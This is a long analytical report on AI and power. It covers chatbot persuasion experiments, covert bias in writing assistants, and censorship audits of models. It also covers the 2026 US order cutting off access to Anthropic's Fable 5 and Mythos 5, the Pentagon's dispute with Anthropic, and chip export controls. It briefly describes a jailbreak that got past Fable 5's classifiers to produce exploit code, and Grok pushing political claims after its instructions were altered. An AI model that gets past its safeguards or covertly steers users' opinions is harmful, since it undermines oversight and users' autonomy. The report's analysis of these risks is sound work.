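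Models that made more claims also made more false ones. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

A technical lead gives a developer only a modest advantage in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had tuned them differently. The researchers also trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A small group could therefore build a persuasive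 chatbot cheaply, but would lack the hundreds of millions of users that a dominant developer has.

### Voters in three countries

Another team tested chatbots that campaigned for real candidates. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, describes the results in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans rated the candidates on a 100-point scale and then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reverses these two figures, but an AFP report in The Star's *Studies* (2025) matches Czarnek's account.

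The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part before the 2025 elections and chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. The effects in the United States had weakened a month later but were still detectable.

A 4-point shift on this scale does not mean that 4 per cent of voters changed sides. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 points to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump. Science News reports that few participants changed how they planned to vote, though a shift of the same size could matter more among undecided voters.

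### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, and the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. The first three experiments used ten British policy issues. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them included four world champions, helped choose the issues, and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

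| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with control | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters came mostly from how fast it produces text. A typical AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, the advantage disappeared. AI may therefore do less well in spoken conversation, where people can't take in 300 words at once, but the experiments used only text.

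The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 participants in the first three experiments. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

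A single conversation in the spring would thus have little effect on a November election. But the owner of a popular chatbot can reach the same people every week, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the owner would have an advantage even if every campaign could use the same model, because the owner decides which positions the model argues for.

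### Influence that users did not ask for

An owner who wanted to influence politics would have good reason to avoid campaigning openly, since customers could leave. A slight slant in ordinary answers would be harder to notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that favoured one answer, which changed both what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

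Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people (abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). An AI assistant suggested ways to complete sentences about subjects such as the death penalty, and participants' opinions moved towards its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggestions, though this figure comes from a news aggregator. Most participants did not notice the change in their opinions. Telling them about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the effect, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

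Chatbots with an undisclosed political bias can also affect decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to divide a city's budget, discuss it with a chatbot and then revise it. The chatbot was liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants did not know that it might be biased. On average, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 points. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0 points. All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group. The researchers measured the effect only immediately after the discussion, so the study does not show how long it lasted.

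Participants who noticed the bias were swayed as much as those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less, but the researchers did not randomly assign that knowledge, so another difference between participants might explain the smaller effect.

A warning can make a model less persuasive if it gives people a partisan reason to distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (equivalent to 30 points out of 100). Among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less. The warned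 participants also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. Every group had a conversation about the misconception, so part of the overall fall could have happened without one, but the difference between the groups is reliable because participants were assigned to them at random.

The warning made these participants less accurate, because ChatGPT was correcting a mistake. Distrust of a chatbot can therefore lead people to reject good information as well as bad. People may also find it easier to resist an argument than an autocomplete suggestion, which most don't recognise as an attempt to persuade them.

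### Political answers from Chinese and Western models

Audits can show whether models already lean to one side politically. *IssueBench* (2025) introduces a set of about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues, and reports that the models tested had strikingly similar biases on most issues. Shared training data or similar tuning is a more likely cause than deliberate steering, because rival owners with different politics would probably have pushed their models in different directions. But users would find it difficult to avoid a shared bias by switching to another company's model.

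The differences are clearer on subjects that the Chinese government censors. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of the Chinese government, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. For ten of the models, the rate of compliance with requests about these claims was less than 10 percentage points below the rate for other political topics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests about these claims (83 per cent) than with requests on other political topics (70 per cent). For the two Chinese developers in the test, the paper attributes part of the low compliance to political censorship rather than caution about propaganda.

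Refusals are the most visible kind of censorship, but *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also counts answers that leave out important information about political figures. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about Chinese figures at relatively high rates, while another Chinese chatbot, Wenxiaoyan, seldom refused them but omitted a great deal. Western companies restrict political answers too. The public version of Google's Gemini had the highest refusal rate of the Western models, and refused questions about Western politicians especially often. The audit relied mostly on Western models to judge what was missing, which may have exaggerated the omissions of non-Western models.

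These differences could begin with the training data, which would contain little criticism of the government if it came mainly from the censored Chinese internet. Developers then tune a model by rewarding the answers they prefer, which could include refusing a question or repeating an official position. Legal duties can affect both stages, and can also lead a company to add a filter that blocks certain answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and rules from 2020 that require companies to filter content and penalise those that do not.

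An auditor can partly separate these causes by running an open-weight model without the company's filter. If the refusals stop, the filter was responsible. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research finding that DeepSeek's R1 model avoided sensitive subjects in several languages, as did models distilled from it. This behaviour therefore seems to come at least partly from training or tuning. A foreign company that distils a Chinese model to save money could also end up with some of the Chinese government's restrictions in its own product.

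### How many votes could a chatbot move?

A change in the share of people who support something is easier to convert into votes than a change on a 100-point scale. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured this share in an experiment with 5,198 Americans, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents by about 13 percentage points, compared with a group that watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, the effect was about 5 points. A three-minute video of a teacher making the case worked equally well, and in a second experiment with 5,267 people, the chatbot did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements.

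This seems to conflict with the finding that AI is more persuasive than experts. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to listen and build rapport, which was less persuasive than presenting facts in the 2025 British experiments.

The researchers also advertised conversations with the chatbot on Meta's platforms and paid people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults, about 1.15 million would have such a conversation. If 5 per cent of them changed their votes as a result, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.

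That calculation assumes a chatbot is as effective in ordinary life as in a paid study. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive outside a study, the median answer was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60 per cent. The table applies these figures to chatbots, which is only a guess. In some rows, opposing messages cancel half of the effect. The last three rows suppose that 50 million American voters already discuss politics with one company's chatbot, so the owner does not need to advertise.

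| How the chatbot reaches voters | People who talk to it | Share of the 5-point effect that survives | Cancelled by the other side | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1.15 million | 100% | None | 57,000 |
| Advertising | 1.15 million | 14% | None | 8,000 |
| Advertising | 1.15 million | 14% | Half | 4,000 |
| Existing users | 50 million | 1% | Half | 12,500 |
| Existing users | 50 million | 14% | Half | 175,000 |
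| Existing users | 50 million | 60% | None | 1.5 million |

The same measured effect gives estimates from 4,000 to 1.5 million votes. These votes would be spread across the country, so a state with 3 per cent of the users would get about 5,000 of the 175,000 votes in the fifth row. That would matter only in a very close race, such as Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, giving him the presidency.

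Even the lower figures may be too high, because they are based on support for a policy rather than votes for a candidate. The largest uncertainty is whether the owner could try to persuade so many users without losing them. Frontier models have close substitutes, and a company caught favouring one party would give the other party's supporters a reason to switch.

Cost estimates are just as sensitive to assumptions. Chen and colleagues calculated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video advertising. But they assumed that, outside the study, the chatbot would keep its full effect and the video only 1 per cent of its effect. If the video kept 14 per cent, it would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

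### What owners have done

The clearest evidence that companies shape political answers in models the public uses comes from China, where developers have a legal duty to do so. The best-known Western case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing the instructions.

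Two months later, xAI itself instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. It removed that instruction after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

These episodes show that a few words in a model's instructions can change its political answers for every user at once, without retraining, but they don't show that anyone's opinion changed. Users noticed quickly because the results were crude, whereas most people in the autocomplete experiments never noticed a milder bias. Publishing the instructions exposes a bias only if it is in them, and a developer could produce the same bias by tuning the model instead.

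Governments outside China have also tried to influence how models answer. Trump issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which DiGiuseppe and Robison cite as a sign that chatbots are becoming part of party politics. The order covers only the models that federal agencies buy, but it could still affect the public if a developer found it simpler to sell everyone the same model.

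To show that a chatbot's owner had shifted public opinion, researchers would need to know when the chatbot's political answers changed and have a record of its users' views before and after. They could then compare those users with similar people who used a different chatbot. Companies hold most of the necessary data, and an owner who had deliberately shifted opinion would have little reason to share it.

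## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. By that night nobody could use them, in the United States or anywhere else. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

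The ban is the most direct test of whether a government's control over a leading AI developer gives it leverage over other states. The US government showed that it could cut off its allies' access to the models within hours. It is much less clear whether it wanted or got anything from them in return.

### From a limited release to a shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. That skill helps both people who maintain software and people who want to break into it, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and agencies. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

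Participants thought the model was very useful. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some of them found at least 129,000 confirmed vulnerabilities between April and July. The consulting firm Booz Allen said one of its analysts reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. These are the participants' own figures, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many were fixed.

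European officials also wanted access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By then, the first American organisations had been using the model for about two months. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement covering ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

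On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like help with a cyberattack.

Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

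The models went offline on 12 June, at least in American time, although Chatham House puts the shutdown a day after the directive. Anthropic's statement is dated 12 June and says the company was already removing access. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), which Fortune published 25 minutes after midnight, also says that the company disabled the models late on Friday. The letter arrived at 10:21 pm in London, so it may already have been Saturday there when the models went offline.

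### The legal tool and the security concern

The government did not publish the directive, so outsiders know its legal basis only from indirect accounts. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, identifies it as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular item, without first making a general rule. A blog is a weak source, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also says that the department later dropped a licence requirement.

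This tool lets the government act quickly and without explaining itself in public. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received evidence only verbally.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account at the end of the month. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and supplier, had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5 (get around its safeguards). Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and feared that hostile users could do the same.

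Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and gave nobody a new ability. It tested other models on the one exploit in the report, and all of them could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company argued that if a flaw like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear criteria and technical evidence.

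If Anthropic's tests are right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get elsewhere, even from a Chinese company. But Anthropic ran those tests itself while preparing to sell shares to the public. It also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A statement from the centre would be better evidence than the company's summary.

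The government's concern still had some basis. Beneath its filters, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, so a complete failure of the filters would have given the public the abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release. Anthropic expected somebody to find a broad jailbreak eventually, and even a narrow one found within three days of the launch might have looked like an early warning. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

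### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, export law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A French engineer therefore could not use Fable 5, whether in San Francisco or Paris.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address or an internet connection shows roughly where users are but not their citizenship. Many users also reach a model through another company's software. If a bank in Chicago has built Fable 5 into its internal tools, Anthropic can see that requests come from the bank but can't see the citizenship of the employees who typed them. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by turning the models off for everyone.

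The ban on foreign employees would have done more damage over time. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), published a week into the shutdown, pointed out that American developers depend on foreign researchers. Keeping the order would therefore have been close to telling Anthropic to stop developing models. The article correctly predicted that the two sides would soon reach an agreement.

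### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The German Marshall Fund dates this step to 30 June, but Anthropic's account and the newspaper's report the next morning support the earlier date. Approving named organisations also avoided the need to check every user's nationality.

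The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic also committed to give government officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued the company's existing work, but the government still gained from the dispute earlier and closer access to a leading developer's models, without needing a new law. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American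 interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

### Access for the EU, Britain and NATO

Allied governments waited longer than American organisations for Mythos 5. The first American organisations got it back after 14 days. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its foreign partners when the controls ended. ENISA's access became public on 10 September, 90 days after the ban, when Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) says the agency was testing the model by then. How much of the delay Washington caused is uncertain, since the EU and Anthropic were still discussing access in July.

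The EU still had some means of defence in the meantime. A spokesman for the European Commission said on 1 July that it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the directive made no exception for allied governments or their testers. Chatham House warned that shutting out foreign safety institutes would leave governments with less evidence about AI and less trust in one another if a crisis came. The directive also shut out Australia's security agencies. In November, Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reported that Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted priority access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

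Access was also contentious at NATO's summit in Ankara in July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which allies could use the most cyber-capable models, but that the argument took place outside the formal sessions. By November, OpenAI had announced that it was giving the alliance's communications agency access to advanced cyber-defence models, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. OpenAI already worked with ENISA and with the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Access to OpenAI's models makes the allies less dependent on Anthropic but no less dependent on the United States, because the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same kind of letter.

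Anthropic has since made its restricted access more systematic. In October, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access, each including Mythos 5.1, for security professionals who pass its checks. On 1 December, qualified security teams in the American public sector could begin using Mythos 5.2 on a government version of Amazon's cloud, including for some work covered by arms-export rules. Anthropic vets users in both arrangements, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it thinks fit.

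### What allies did next

The immediate reaction in Europe was angry and crossed party lines. Gabriel Attal, a centrist French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, both on the nationalist right, joined the calls for European AI. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

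But the ban did little practical damage. AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 and not restricted, that open-weight models were only months behind, and that European public services had not yet built much on American models. A cut-off gives little leverage when the target has a good substitute. A similar order might do far more harm in a few years if hospitals and tax offices relied on one model, or if it covered every American developer.

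Allied governments responded partly by moving closer to the United States. In late June, while the ban was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. At about the same time, G7 leaders met in France, where officials discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had lunch with the leaders and called for an American-led coalition with binding safety standards.

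A trusted-partner scheme would make access more predictable, but it would also formalize Washington's control of it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed.

The ban also strengthened the case for supporting domestic developers such as France's Mistral. The European Commission's recent Tech Sovereignty Package puts more money into such support. But some decisions that look like responses to the ban probably had other causes. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product, and a decision of that size normally takes much longer than a few weeks.

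Building a European frontier model would be very expensive. Meta planned $125 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, but its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU had scaled down its plans for large AI computing centres and repeatedly delayed a law meant to speed up data-centre construction.

AI Frontiers therefore suggests that Europe should also look for leverage of its own. American developers are so short of computing power that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for more. Countries that could host large data centres would therefore have leverage, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan already have it because of their role in chip production.

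Chinese open-weight models are another alternative, and Washington cannot switch them off. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. There is more evidence of interest in these models than of customers switching to them because of the ban. Companies already used them because they were cheap, and with GPT-5.5 still available, few customers needed a Chinese replacement. If European use of Chinese models had risen much more than American use in late June, when users in both places had lost Fable 5, that would suggest that Europeans feared another cut-off.

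### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the directive arrived, Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department had started using Claude in March 2025, and that September it insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. According to its court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

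The department refused those terms. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk. Chatham House says no American company had been designated one before. The designation allows the department to keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' defence work.

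Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

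The California judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The appeals court concluded instead that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

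The appeals court's majority decided that FASCSA, a law on the security of government purchasing, does not require a supplier to have bad intentions, and that the risk of the model not doing what the armed forces needed was enough. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. The department argued that a refusal in the middle of an operation could cost lives.

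Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three selected cases are weak evidence for this prediction, since appeals courts rarely rehear cases in full.

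Neither the state nor the developer has completely prevailed. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic from its contracts but has not made it accept the disputed terms, so Anthropic has kept its two restrictions but lost the business. By Weber's definition of power, each has shown that it can resist the other, but neither has fully carried out its own will.

In June, by contrast, Anthropic complied within a few hours. The Commerce Department only needed the company to stop providing foreign access, whereas the Pentagon needed a willing supplier. A government that uses a developer to pressure other countries usually only needs it to withhold access, so the Pentagon's difficulties would not protect an ally from being cut off.

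The designation may affect other developers most. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into a tool against any American company whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. A developer watching this dispute may accept "all lawful uses" without objecting.

### Leverage, security or confusion?

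The Portulans Institute interprets the June directive to mean that the United States deliberately used its control of AI to pressure its allies, and Axios places the episode within a more transactional American approach to alliances. In favour of this reading, the first group to get Mythos 5 back was entirely American, allies had to wait, and the EU joined an American supply-chain initiative while the ban was in force.

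However, Washington is not publicly known to have asked its allies for anything in return for access. Coercion works best when the target knows what would end the pressure, as Iran did when reconnecting its banks became part of the nuclear talks. The EU might well have joined Pax Silica without the ban, because governments seldom negotiate such agreements in two weeks. And if Washington's real target had been the EU, it would have had little reason to bar foreign researchers from working on the models at Anthropic's offices.

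The evidence more strongly supports the view that the ban was a security measure with side effects. The order followed a specific report, and the government lifted it after Anthropic had addressed the technique described there. The government restored access first to organisations it already trusted. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. Officials' concern therefore went beyond one company or one jailbreak.

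Nationality is a poor guide to danger, which weakens this explanation. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, while ENISA and Britain's testers were not the threat. AI Frontiers plausibly suggests that the government may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. No federal law gave it a clear power to recall an AI model. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei had resisted. If they asked before issuing the directive, they probably intended the shutdown for Americans, with the allies' loss of access as a side effect.

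Some observers suspected that the administration simply wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon dispute makes this believable, and the judge in the California case found retaliation in a related decision. But the restrictions on OpenAI and the quick settlement suggest that this is not the full explanation.

Chatham House emphasises the confusion in US policy. On 2 June the president signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for testing before release. Ten days later, his administration banned foreign access to two models whose safeguards the government had already helped to test. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, found it absurd that officials were willing to sell advanced chips to China but not to let Britain use the best American models. The Pentagon was also treating Anthropic as a risk while the company's engineers were reportedly helping the National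 Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

Confusion explains why these policies contradict one another but not the timing of the order, which Amazon's report explains. The most likely account combines the two, with officials acting in a hurry on a real security worry and using a legal tool that fitted the problem badly. Deliberate pressure on allies is the least supported of the three explanations, although officials could have noticed the leverage only after issuing the order.

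Allied governments have to plan for what Washington can do, whatever its motive was in June. But the episode is a weak test of how much a government could gain from such a cut-off, because it lasted less than three weeks and a comparable American model remained available. It would take a longer ban with a clear demand attached to show whether allies would give way. Publishing the directive, or records of the Commerce Department's talks with European officials, would help settle the question of motive. So would a later case in which two allies had equally good security but only the one that had just made a trade concession got the model.

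## Export controls on AI chips and computing

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. It barred foreigners from Anthropic's models for only 18 days, so the chip controls are a better test of whether a chokepoint gives lasting leverage. A government can use a chokepoint to keep a rival weak, or it can offer to restore supply if the rival changes its policy. American officials usually describe the chip controls as a way to keep China weak, but they have also bargained with them.

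### Four years of rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences. Its first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A year later BIS closed some gaps. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS stopped judging chips by how fast they exchange data and began judging them by performance density, so slowing a chip's connections no longer made it exportable. BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries, because China was using firms in third countries to get around the rules.

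In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added further rules on chip production. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that the rules were meant to hold back advanced weapons and AI with military uses. The following month the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers.

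The Trump administration then loosened several controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). That summer it let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the much stronger H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. A BIS official said the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", which is close to Jensen Huang's argument for keeping China dependent on American chips.

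### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. A 2023 rule banned exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't specify whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power.

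BIS released a rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides the equivalent of more than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a company with headquarters in China or certain other restricted countries. Computing power is added up across any data centres that share work. The rule also applies to chips already in place, so an operator that starts serving such a customer needs its own licence. Using an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule, and neither does training a model on a restricted company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

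The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that files monthly reports. It makes exceptions for systems that recommend content, and Chinese companies may continue to rent from data centres inside the United States, where the US government can monitor them more easily.

Operators that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS guidance of 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends partly on decisions it has not yet made.

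The rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and that it had backed a bill that would have extended its authority. An operator could cite both facts in court. But BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already banned such rentals, a position that surprised many of the companies involved.

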